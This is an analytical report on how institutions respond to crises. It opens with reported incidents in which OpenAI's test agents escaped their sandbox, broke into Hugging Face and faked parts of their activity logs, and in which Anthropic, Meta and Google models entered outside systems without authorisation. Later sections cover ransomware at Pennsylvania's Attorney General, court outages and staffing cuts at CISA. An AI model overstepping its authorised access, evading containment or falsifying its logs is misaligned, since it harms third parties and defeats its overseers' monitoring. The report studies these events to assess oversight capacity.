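OpenAI was slower. Its first warning came almost eight weeks before the alert of 19 July. It began stopping the tests on the day of that alert, but it took until 25 July to end all training and use of the main model, and until 29 July to find and shut down one more version from the same family. Full shutdown therefore took ten days from the alert, even though OpenAI was willing and had the models on its own machines. The most dangerous activity ended much earlier, but the delay is still a reason to doubt that an emergency shutdown would take only an hour.

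### What each responder needed

Hugging Face's security staff did most of the urgent work. They cut off the agents, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials. They needed intact logs, control of their own network and enough people to work around the clock. They also needed an AI model to read the logs, which contained more than 17,000 events, too many to reconstruct by hand in a reasonable time.

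For that last need, Hugging Face first tried outside providers' commercial models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai on its own hardware, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before they need it.

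OpenAI had the staff and the records, but it lacked monitoring in the right place and clear rules about who should act on a warning. The monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The people who led the response on 5 July did not understand what the agents' message board meant, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

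OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect its models to the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Making the connection depended on both companies having usable records and someone to answer the other's questions.

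Law enforcement was informed of the intrusion but played no visible part in containing it. Forlini cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face told the FBI, which declined to comment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI's list of its partners in the response includes lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and the affected companies, but no public agency. To do much in the time available, police would have needed both companies' logs and people able to read them.

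Regulators responded later still, and they needed the power to demand records. California's Attorney General opened the investigation that led to November's lawsuit. The only outside researchers OpenAI had let in were from METR and Redwood. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company handled the problem.

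### Why California's law required no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. The only other possible ground for a report was the act's provision on models that deceive their developer. According to KQED, that provision did not apply because the act excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

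The exclusion looks narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reports METR's finding that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the provision applied. The lawyer would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is much harder. Snow's reading is reasonable, but neither the companies nor the state has tested it in court.

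A duty to report would have changed little in July. The report would have been due on 4 August, fifteen days after 20 July and two weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure. A report about the events of late May would have been far more useful, since it would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in, but the act doesn't cover near misses of that kind. Even if it did, someone at the Office of Emergency Services would have had to see why the report mattered, when OpenAI's own on-call staff still saw no need to stop the test on 27 June.

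### Later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

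The search also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had found this incident in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It says it has now told everyone affected, and it has given METR wider access than OpenAI did, including to records from outside the period of the incidents.

Public bodies were slightly more involved in two other cases. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. The European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that allegedly took control of a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's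 takeover* (2026). The public learned of that incident only in September, from Reuters.

According to Mission Local, Meta has also disclosed that its models accessed outside systems without authorisation. Google confirmed a similar case, which The Indian Express covered in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

### The European Commission's enquiries

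The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, almost three weeks after the intrusion ended. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of their models. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

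*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said officially on 6 December that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Among other things, it wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

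The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were undergoing internal tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already disputing the point in October. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the AI Office's staff and its power to impose fines will make no difference here.

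### The same intrusion at a weakened victim

Everything under this heading is inference. Suppose a ransomware attack had hit Hugging Face a week before the same agents arrived on 11 July.

If the security staff had been missing or fully occupied, the alerts would still have gone off over the weekend, but nobody would have connected them on Monday. The next person to notice would probably have been at OpenAI on 19 July, when activity inside OpenAI's own network set off an alert that did not depend on Hugging Face. Stopping the tests would also have stopped the agents, so the intrusion would have lasted about eight days instead of two. That estimate assumes the models were running on the machines of a developer willing to turn them off, and there would have been no such limit if a criminal group had been running them.

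If the logs had been gone, Hugging Face could still have disconnected its servers, but it could not have worked out what the agents took. It used network records to rule out a bulk copy of an internal database. Without those records, it would have had to treat every credential as stolen and warn customers who were in no danger. It also could not have answered OpenAI's question on 20 July. OpenAI could probably have worked out the connection from its own records, but more slowly.

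A total network outage would have protected Hugging Face, since the agents could not have entered servers that were offline. A partial outage that left the public servers running but cut off the staff's messaging and administrative tools would have been worse, because the agents could have kept working and the staff would have had no way to stop them. An outage could also have taken down the fallback AI model, which ran on the company's own hardware. Because the commercial models were refusing to help, the log analysis would then have stopped.

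Hugging Face could have hired more outside investigators if the same ransomware had not already kept them busy elsewhere. Once it had exhausted that option, it would have needed government help, and the US cyber defence agency has lost about a third of its staff.

Anthropic's incidents offer some indirect support for this reasoning. Nothing suggests that the affected organisations were in crisis, yet the first two that Anthropic contacted had detected nothing, so discovery depended on Anthropic reviewing its own records. Many organisations may therefore already be about as poorly equipped to notice an intrusion as the weakened Hugging Face imagined here.

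### Were public institutions needed at all?

One could draw the opposite lesson from July, that the condition of public institutions may not matter very much for events of this size. A private company found the intruders and shut them out in two days, another private company stopped the models, and the two worked out together what happened. No court issued an order, and no regulator had to act. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and its later review found no effect on customer data.

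That seems right for containment. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own hardware and unusually capable staff, and a hospital or a small manufacturer could not have done the same. The agents were also looking for the answers to a test, and they were fairly careful. A Hugging Face engineer quoted by Forlini noticed that they had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. If the intruder had meant to do damage, a slow response over the weekend would have been much more dangerous.

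The argument is weaker when it comes to what OpenAI knew before July. Private cooperation produced a detailed account of the attack, but OpenAI decided which questions the outside researchers could pursue. Members of Congress have asked for key records with little success. An attorney general or the AI Office can compel answers. That work can survive an outage of a few days, but because it takes months, it is much more vulnerable to losing experienced investigators and lawyers.

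## The 2025 ransomware attack on Pennsylvania's Attorney General

In August 2025, criminals encrypted files at the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, which prosecutes crimes, enforces consumer law and defends the state in lawsuits. The office kept its staff of about 1,200 and the courts stayed open, but its lawyers could not open their case files, and judges paused many of its civil cases for weeks. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a similar attack there could delay the law's enforcement.

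### Six weeks without case files

The office detected the attack on Saturday 9 August, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Notice of Data Incident* (2025). By Monday its website, email and landlines were down. On Tuesday Cara Greenhall, who ran its injury and damages litigation in Philadelphia, wrote to a judge that staff could not access any litigation data. Without it, they could not contact witnesses, exchange evidence with the other side or answer court filings on time. Her letter, which appears in the Philadelphia Court of Common Pleas' *Stay of Post-Conviction Litigation for PA Office of Attorney General* (2025), included a mobile number and referred the judge to the office's X account for news.

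The systems that the public uses came back first. The website returned on 13 August, two days after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Office of Attorney General Website is Back Online* (2025), and staff began to regain their email by 18 August. By 29 August most staff had email and the main phone line worked. The case files took much longer. In late September, six weeks after the attack, the office still could not proceed with litigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Courts extend pause on Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office cases*.

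On 29 August, Attorney General Dave Sunday confirmed that the attackers wanted money and that the office had not paid (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Provides Latest Developments on Outside Interruption*, 2025). SecurityWeek reported that a group called Inc Ransom later claimed to have stolen 5.7 terabytes of data, including files from many of the office's investigative units. In its November notice, the office said only that intruders may have opened some files, including ones with names, Social Security numbers and medical information.

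If the group stole files, as it claims, that part of the damage is permanent, because the thieves still have their copies after the office restores its own. An attorney general investigating an AI company might hold trade secrets, details of security flaws and the names of employees who reported problems. After a theft like this, an engineer who finds a problem might decide not to report it.

### What the courts paused and what carried on

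Judges responded with stays, orders that suspend a case. On 13 August, the Philadelphia Court of Common Pleas, a state court, paused the office's civil cases for 30 days. It then extended the pause to 14 October in *Stay of Litigation for PA Office of Attorney General* (2025). The court also paused post-conviction cases, in which people challenge their criminal convictions.

The federal court in the same city, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, was less willing to wait. On 19 August it issued a 30-day stay of civil cases (*Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office Cyberattack*, 2025). On 17 September a second order of the same name (2025) extended the stay to 2 October and ruled out any further extension.

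Philadelphia's state court counted nearly 200 paused cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Courts have halted Pa. Attorney General's Office cases after a ransomware attack*. The statewide number was higher because the other two federal districts and several county courts also issued stays, though not all at the same time. The Monroe County Court of Common Pleas issued its order, *Stay of Civil Litigation for Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General* (2025), on 3 September, so deadlines there presumably kept running for three weeks after the attack unless a judge extended them individually.

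Much of the office's other work continued. Its agents arrested a man after a standoff in Venango County, the public could file complaints again within days, and lawyers went to court. The office claimed on 14 August that its work had "continued unabated", two days after Greenhall wrote that her lawyers could not proceed with litigation. On 18 August, Sunday more carefully described every division as running "to a degree" in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Office of Attorney General Email Access Being Restored* (2025). His description seems about right, since an agent can make an arrest without the office's servers but a lawyer in a three-year-old lawsuit can do very little without the file.

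The office also said on 29 August that it did not expect any prosecution, investigation or civil case to suffer "solely" because of the attack. The office had an interest in saying this, and it made the forecast less than three weeks into the outage, before it knew what the attackers had taken. The forecast is still plausible for most cases, because the stays protected the office from missing deadlines. The delays probably harmed the opposing parties more. Greenhall's section defends the state against injury claims, so some of those waiting were injured people seeking compensation. Some of those with paused post-conviction cases were presumably waiting in prison.

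### What a pause does to enforcement

An order about a different problem shows most clearly how a stay works. When the federal government ran out of funding on 1 October 2025, the US Justice Department suspended its civil litigation. The next day, *Certain Matters Pending Before the United States District Court* (2025), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, paused the US government's civil cases in central Pennsylvania. Filing deadlines stopped, and each would move back by the number of days the stay lasted. Trial dates remained on the calendar unless the judge in the case changed them, and anyone affected could ask that judge for an exemption.

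A civil penalty case can continue after such a delay, but it may have to wait longer for a new trial date.

Evidence is more of a problem, because it can be lost while a case is stayed. Witnesses forget things or move away, and many companies delete computer logs automatically after 30 or 90 days. In a case about an AI model, the logs of what the model did could be most of the evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has a duty to keep relevant records, and a letter reminding it of this takes an hour to write. But somebody has to know which company to write to, and that information may be in the encrypted files. Stays also apply only to existing cases, so the time limit for bringing a new one normally keeps running.

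A pause could do the most harm to a request for an urgent injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a temporary injunction within a day if waiting would cause irreparable harm, so a delay of several weeks defeats the purpose. The Eastern District allowed for this by letting any judge lift the stay in a case with extenuating circumstances and letting any litigant whose rights would suffer file an objection.

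Philadelphia's state court made no such allowance in its September order, which exempted only dismissals the parties had agreed to. The order also required the office's lawyers to attach a request for a stay when they entered a new case it covered. Read literally, this rule could have required a lawyer to request an emergency order and a delay at the same time. A judge would almost certainly have made an exception, but the lawyer would have had to spend time arguing for it.

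### Who could have sought an emergency order against an AI developer?

Suppose an AI model had been breaking into Pennsylvania companies' computers in late August 2025 and its developer had refused to turn it off. Any account of what would have happened is inference, because no request to shut down such a model reached a court.

The Attorney General's office could probably have asked a court for a temporary order. Such a request needs a complaint, a sworn statement from someone who knows the facts, and a lawyer to argue it. The evidence would have been new and come from the victims, so the loss of old files would have mattered little. The office would also have had to fit the facts to an existing law, such as the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which would have been awkward with or without the ransomware attack.

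This would have been much harder two weeks earlier. From 11 to 13 August, victims could not have reached the office by website, email or landline, and would have needed a lawyer's mobile number or help from the police. The office would also have needed someone to explain to a judge what the model was doing, and it may not have had such a person even before the attack.

Others could have gone to court instead. Pennsylvania's consumer protection law also lets county district attorneys seek injunctions. A company whose computers the model had entered could have sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The US Justice Department or the attorney general of the developer's home state could also have acted. California has a similar backup, because district attorneys and some city attorneys can enforce the unfair competition law that Attorney General Rob Bonta used against OpenAI. It is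 unclear how well a rural district attorney would do against a frontier developer.

These backups are not fully independent of each other. Researchers attributed the Pennsylvania attack to flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used remote-access product, according to The Record's *Pennsylvania AG says recovery continues after office refused to pay ransomware gang*. Another prosecutor's office with the same unpatched product could have lost its systems in the same month, which would be a common-cause failure. The security company Comparitech counted seven confirmed ransomware attacks on US government bodies that August, and an attack on Nevada shut down nearly all of the state government's systems.

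A government shutdown, unrelated to the attack, then weakened the federal backup. The Justice Department suspended its civil litigation on 1 October, when Philadelphia's stay of the Attorney General's cases still had almost two weeks left. Federal law lets employees work through a shutdown if life or property is in danger, so the department could presumably have handled an emergency, but with fewer staff.

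Ohl's *Ransomware attack targeting Pa. attorney general leads to case delays* mentions two other attacks on state attorneys general, in Illinois in 2021 and Virginia in 2025. Including Pennsylvania's, that is three attacks on 50 offices in five years, or 1.2% per office per year. If each outage lasts 52 days, the time from 11 August to 2 October, a given office is down about 0.17% of the time. An AI emergency at a random time would therefore have about a 1 in 600 chance of occurring while that office was down.

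Ohl was not trying to count every attack, so the true rate is probably higher. Even if it were five times as high, the figure would stay below 1%, far less than the 10% assumed earlier for shocks to the whole response chain. An AI emergency is therefore unlikely to coincide with this kind of outage by chance. A coincidence becomes more likely if someone times an attack on the office to protect an AI operation, or if one flaw disables many offices at once.

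### Kansas, Ukraine and New Orleans

Pennsylvania's judges could pause cases in an orderly way because their own computers worked. In Kansas, affiliates of a Russian-based ransomware group broke into the courts' own systems on 12 October 2023, according to Chief Justice Marla Luckert's *Judicial Branch Systems Returning From Cyberattack Stronger* (2024). The courts took electronic filing and case management offline, and lawyers went back to paper. The state Supreme Court declared clerks' offices legally "inaccessible", which let judges excuse late filings, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Supreme Court issues new order about court operations*. The trial courts had their systems back by early January and cleared the backlog of paper by May. The appeals courts stayed on paper until 17 June 2024, eight months after the attack, according to Legal Newsline's *Kansas resumes electronic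 filing for appeals after cybersecurity incident* (2024). Luckert told legislators that full recovery would cost $2.6 million, KSHB reported.

The attack disrupted trial courts in all of Kansas's 105 counties except Johnson County, which had not yet joined the new statewide case system. The shared system spread the failure, but it also sped up the recovery. The Kansas Judicial Branch's *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog* reports that about a dozen clerks from several districts worked through other courts' backlogs, which the old separate systems would not have allowed. But the online portal for orders protecting people from abuse and stalking was down until December, so victims presumably had to apply on paper.

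Chicago's Cook County Circuit Court is now in a similar position. An attack on 26 November 2026 disrupted its filing and records, and lawyers have had to file on paper and in person while hearings go ahead, according to Henderson (2026), in *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch*. By 5 December the court had restored some online records but not electronic filing, according to The Chicago Focal's *Cook County Court Online Records Partially Restored After Cyberattack, E-Filing Still Down* (2026).

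A cyberattack on 19 December 2024 led Ukraine's Justice Ministry to suspend about 60 state registers, including those for property, companies, births and marriages. Olha Stefanishyna, the justice minister, blamed Russia. Registry offices recorded births and deaths on paper, but many property sales had to wait because notaries could not check ownership. A pro-Russian hacking group claimed to have destroyed the backups too, but the ministry restored the registers in stages over about a month, so it must have had usable copies. Losing registers like these could delay an AI shutdown order, since an official may need the company register to find out who owns a data centre.

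Hurricane Katrina disrupted the criminal courts of New Orleans far more severely in August 2005. *Criminal Justice Collapse* (2006), by the law professors Brandon Garrett and Tania Tetlow, describes a court system that closed, a police force in disarray, and very few remaining prosecutors and public defenders. About 8,000 people, mostly poor and facing minor charges, were held in prisons around the state without knowing when they would see a judge. Floodwater ruined evidence in the courthouse basement. The public defenders were funded largely by traffic fines, so when the city emptied they lost their income and laid off most of their lawyers. Judges held some hearings at a makeshift jail in the bus station, but jury trials did not resume until June 2006, about nine months after the storm.

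### Why some courts were delayed and others collapsed

The length of the disruption does not explain the difference. Kansas's appeals courts worked on paper for eight months, nearly as long as New Orleans went without jury trials, but they handled cases throughout.

Staff and money seem to matter much more than computers. When Pennsylvania and Kansas lost their computers, the people who knew the work could still do much of it slowly with paper and mobile phones. In New Orleans, the lawyers, witnesses and potential jurors had scattered across the country and the money to pay defenders had run out, so too few people were left to do the work by hand. This fits the earlier point that California's Attorney General would suffer more from losing the few lawyers who understand AI than from losing the office's computers.

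Outside help also mattered. Kansas could send clerks between districts, and Pennsylvania's judges could protect the Attorney General's office when it couldn't protect its own cases. In New Orleans, the flood hit the police, the jail, the prosecutors, the defenders and the court at the same time. Garrett and Tetlow argue that legal deference to local control then slowed the federal help that might have replaced them.

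They also blame years of local neglect for making the system so easy to break. Funding public defenders from traffic fines was a poor arrangement long before the storm, but it failed completely only when the traffic stopped. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing that earlier weakness can turn a shock into a collapse. But it is only one city, and a flood of that size would also have closed a well-funded court, though perhaps for less time.

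## The US cyber defence agency after losing a third of its staff

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the US government's civilian computer networks and helps companies, states and cities defend theirs. Buyouts, layoffs and early retirements cut its staff from about 3,300 in January 2025 to about 2,200 by mid-2026. If an AI emergency had occurred in 2026, the agency would already have been short of staff.

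### What CISA can order and what it can only advise

Congress created CISA in 2018 as the lead civilian agency for cybersecurity. It runs an operations centre day and night, warns others about the flaw or attacker involved in an incident, and helps victims recover. Its threat hunters look for intruders that have not set off an alarm. They would be useful in an AI incident, since the first two organisations Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins had not noticed them.

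CISA can give orders only to federal civilian agencies. It keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are exploiting, and these agencies must fix each one by a set date, as CISA (2025) explained in a July alert. Power companies, cloud providers, AI developers and everyone else get advice that they can ignore.

If AI agents broke into one federal department, CISA could order the others to fix the same vulnerability. If the agents attacked a water utility, CISA could offer to help. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, as in the earlier example, CISA might be able to trace it, but somebody else would have to order the cloud provider to switch the machines off. CISA could do little if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, because that might not involve a network attack.

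CISA also has to find out about an incident before it can help. In September 2026 it was still finalising a regulation on incident reporting, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Until the regulation takes effect, CISA depends largely on victims choosing to report incidents.

### How many people left, and when

The table's headcounts for 2023 and May 2025 come from CyberScoop, which took them from shutdown plans of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Those for January and December 2025 come from MeriTalk, and the latest comes from Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026).

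| Date | CISA employees | Change from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,117 | −6% |
| January 2025 | about 3,300 | |
| May 2025 | 2,540 | −23% |
| December 2025 | 2,389 | −28% |
| Mid-2026 | about 2,200 | −33% |

Press reports put the loss at more than a third much earlier. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) did so in June 2025, when the most recent official headcount was down by only 23%. Timing probably explains the difference, because many federal employees had accepted an offer to stop work but stay on the payroll for some months. About 65% of the year's departures from 22 major agencies came in its second half, when these deferred resignations took effect, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. CISA may therefore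 have lost many people's work months before they dropped out of its headcount.

Homeland Security as a whole shrank by only about 1%, the smallest fall of any agency in GAO's report, so the much larger loss at its cyber defence agency is not visible in the department's total.

Staff numbers do not show how well an agency performs. An agency could lose a third of its staff and protect the country just as well if it dropped only work that nobody needed, or lose a tenth and be unable to do something important if the people who left were the only ones who knew how.

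### Which work lost people

The cuts seem to have hit staff who worked with outside organisations hardest. CISA laid off almost everyone in its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which ran its partnerships with companies and other governments, according to a CyberScoop report cited in ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes*. The agency also cut its funding for a centre that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity. In March 2025, Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security secretary, ended a council through which the agency worked with industry.

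*One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the layoffs also included members of CISA's red teams, technical staff who attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) adds that CISA had less capacity for threat hunting. More than a dozen senior leaders had left by June 2025. About 70 employees moved to other Homeland Security offices, and just over 30 moved from other offices to CISA.

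In an AI incident, losing partnership staff may matter as much as losing technical staff. CISA can't compel a developer or cloud provider to do anything, so it needs contacts there who trust it enough to answer honestly. Those relationships take years to build and are usually lost when the staff member who built them leaves.

Evidence that the cuts harmed CISA's work is thin. Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator that they had experienced "reduced responsiveness and support" (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). This is evidence about performance, but it is second-hand and unquantified. In August 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to investigate, acknowledging in their letter that "little is known" about the effect on CISA's programmes (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). GAO replied that it was still deciding whether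 to do so.

### Two shutdowns in six months

Government shutdowns kept more people away from work than the cuts did, although only for weeks at a time. When Congress fails to fund the agency, most of its staff have to stay at home. The plan for the shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 kept 889 of 2,540 employees at work, compared with 960 of 3,117 in the 2023 plan. The emergency staff had shrunk by 7% and the whole workforce by 19%, so CISA seems to have protected its most urgent work fairly well.

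During that shutdown, on 10 October, the administration began another round of layoffs at CISA. The agency could still issue an emergency order with a skeleton staff. On 15 October, it ordered federal agencies to secure network equipment made by F5, after hackers working for a foreign state had stolen some of the company's source code, according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025).

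As the same shutdown began, a law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats also lapsed, on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it only temporarily in November. During the gap, cautious company lawyers had good reason to advise against telling CISA about an attack. It is hard to know how often companies withheld warnings, because there is no record of the ones they didn't send.

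The second shutdown, which began in February 2026, affected only Homeland Security. About five weeks into it, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a House committee that about 60% of his staff were on forced leave and the rest were working without pay. The agency had 1,000 vacancies, and six members of its threat hunting and incident response team had resigned on a single day. He said the shutdown was delaying binding orders to agencies and limiting the help CISA could give after an incident, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. Andersen had a reason to stress the damage because he wanted Congress to end the shutdown, but Congress could check a claim as specific as six resignations in a day.

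He also expected the loss of capacity to outlast the shutdown, because skilled people would see CISA as an unreliable employer.

The two shutdowns covered roughly eleven of the 25 weeks before his testimony. Eleven weeks is about 11% of the period from January 2025 to December 2026, close to the 10% assumed for shocks in the earlier arithmetic. Anyone can also read in the news when a shutdown starts, so an attacker can easily plan around it.

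### Rehiring up to December 2026

The administration changed course in March, when Andersen announced that CISA would hire more than 300 people. In June, MeriTalk reported that about 180 tentative offers would go out that month. By 9 September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). If they all arrived and nobody else left, the agency would have about 2,450 employees, still 26% fewer than in January 2025. Hiring at this pace is too slow to help in an emergency that lasts a few weeks.

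Markwayne Mullin, the current Homeland Security secretary, wants to hire about 600 people over roughly a year, according to The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee* (2026). That would bring the agency to about 2,800 staff. But the administration's budget request for 2027 would eliminate roughly 870 CISA positions. Members of the House spending committee backed about $400 million more than the request, including $31 million for critical hires, but by August the full House had not voted on the increase. This uncertainty gives anyone with a private-sector offer good reason to hesitate before joining the agency.

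CISA has also lacked a permanent director since January 2025. In November 2026 the president nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). Geller (2026) reported in *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* that LoSapio avoided questions about budget and staffing at his confirmation hearing.

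The agency seems to have coped quite well under its acting director, Nick Andersen. In *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026), politicians from both parties praise him, and John Zangardi, a former Homeland Security official, says morale has recovered from a low point a year earlier. Mark Montgomery, of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues for a confirmed director, who can compete better for the agency's priorities at the White House. Whether the director is confirmed could affect how quickly somebody takes charge in an AI emergency involving several agencies.

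### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a server without a password. CISA urged everyone to install them the same day and said it had not yet seen any attacks (Hale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). On the evening of Monday 26 October, it added the flaws to its catalogue and gave federal agencies until Thursday to fix them (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). CISA rarely shortens its usual three-week deadline, according to The Record.

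The smaller agency therefore acted quickly. The five days between the advice and the order probably had little to do with staffing, because CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after somebody has at least tried to exploit it. CISA's F5 order suggests it could have acted sooner on the threat alone. But during those days experts were playing down the danger of mass attacks, because nobody had yet published working attack code.

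It is less clear what the attackers achieved. CISA would not discuss possible victims, and it counts failed attempts as exploitation. Security companies reported thousands of failed attempts. Two of those companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. According to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026), Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel was more convinced after CISA's listing and spoke of "by far the highest quality confirmation" of attacks.

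The order applied only to federal agencies. Worldwide, owners had patched just over 10 million of 42 million PHP services by 27 October, according to the internet-scanning company Censys. More staff at CISA would probably not have raised that number much, because many of the unpatched sites run versions too old to update and most owners have never dealt with CISA.

Staffing at CISA doesn't explain the flaws either, and the weak institution in this episode was arguably the non-profit foundation that maintains PHP. Researchers had found the flaws two years earlier, but the foundation decided that attackers could not use them and did not fix them. The security company Calif then used an AI model to find a way to exploit them, according to 凤凰网's *美国CISA确认黑客已利用PHP高危漏洞进行攻击，要求联邦民事机构3日内完成系统修复* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report adds that PHP has been short of money for years and that projects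 like it struggle to pay for security audits.

Events in October tested how quickly CISA could issue a warning and an order, which takes only a few people. No wave of successful attacks came, so CISA did not have to help hundreds of hacked organisations at once, which would take far more people.

### Attacks on utilities and the Treasury

Attacks on utilities are a better test of that kind of help. By August, during the war with Iran, CISA and the FBI were helping utilities respond to cyberattacks that affected at least 12 states, and some US officials suspected Iran. Federal agencies also warned in August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against critical infrastructure. In October, *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (Jones, 2026) reported attacks on key industrial sites.

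The war may explain why there were so many attacks. Staffing could affect whether a utility gets help and how long it waits, but a count of attacks doesn't measure either. The best clue, though indirect, is that Andersen has made regional field workers a hiring priority, presumably because he thinks CISA has too few.

The Treasury breach is even weaker evidence. In late November, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, took some of its systems offline after an intruder got in. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) covers a 1 December hearing where members of Congress raised the breach with four financial regulators. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed it partly on a rollback of guardrails. Until the Treasury explains how the intruder got in, nobody can tell whether a fully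 staffed CISA would have prevented or shortened the breach. The CIA and the FBI also suffered breaches recently, which suggests that even well-funded agencies get hacked.

Jonathan Gould, who runs the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, said at the hearing that the agency draws on the Treasury's cybersecurity resources. This probably saves money and gives the regulator better protection than it could afford alone, but trouble at the Treasury could also weaken the regulator.

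### Does CISA need the people it lost?

The department first defended the cuts by criticising CISA's past work. An official announcing the October 2025 layoffs said that the agency had focused on "censorship, branding and electioneering" and was now getting back to its mission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). In January 2026, Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, told a House committee that "we have the staff that we need", Utility Dive reported.

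The PHP response and the shutdown plans support part of this defence, because CISA kept doing its most urgent work quickly. But red teams and threat hunters have nothing to do with branding. The department has also largely abandoned Gottumukkala's claim. In June, Mullin said, "We are about half-staffed from what we need to be". He was probably speaking loosely, because that would literally mean CISA needs about 4,400 people, and he is aiming for 2,800. He still doesn't want to replace everyone who left.

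A second defence is that private companies can do much of the work. Hugging Face stopped its intruders without visible government help, and security companies spotted many of the PHP attacks. But few victims are as capable as Hugging Face, and two well-known security companies had to retract their findings that week. Mullin himself told Congress that "we can't expect Meta or Google to do it on their own".

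The administration also hoped that AI could make up for lost staff, as the federal chief information officer told Nextgov in August 2025. This is more plausible now, since CISA's threat hunters could presumably use a model to analyse attack logs, as Hugging Face did. But AI also increases their workload. It turned two neglected PHP flaws into an emergency, and Andersen worries that newly found vulnerabilities will overwhelm infrastructure operators. AI also seems unlikely to replace an official whom a utility manager knows and trusts.

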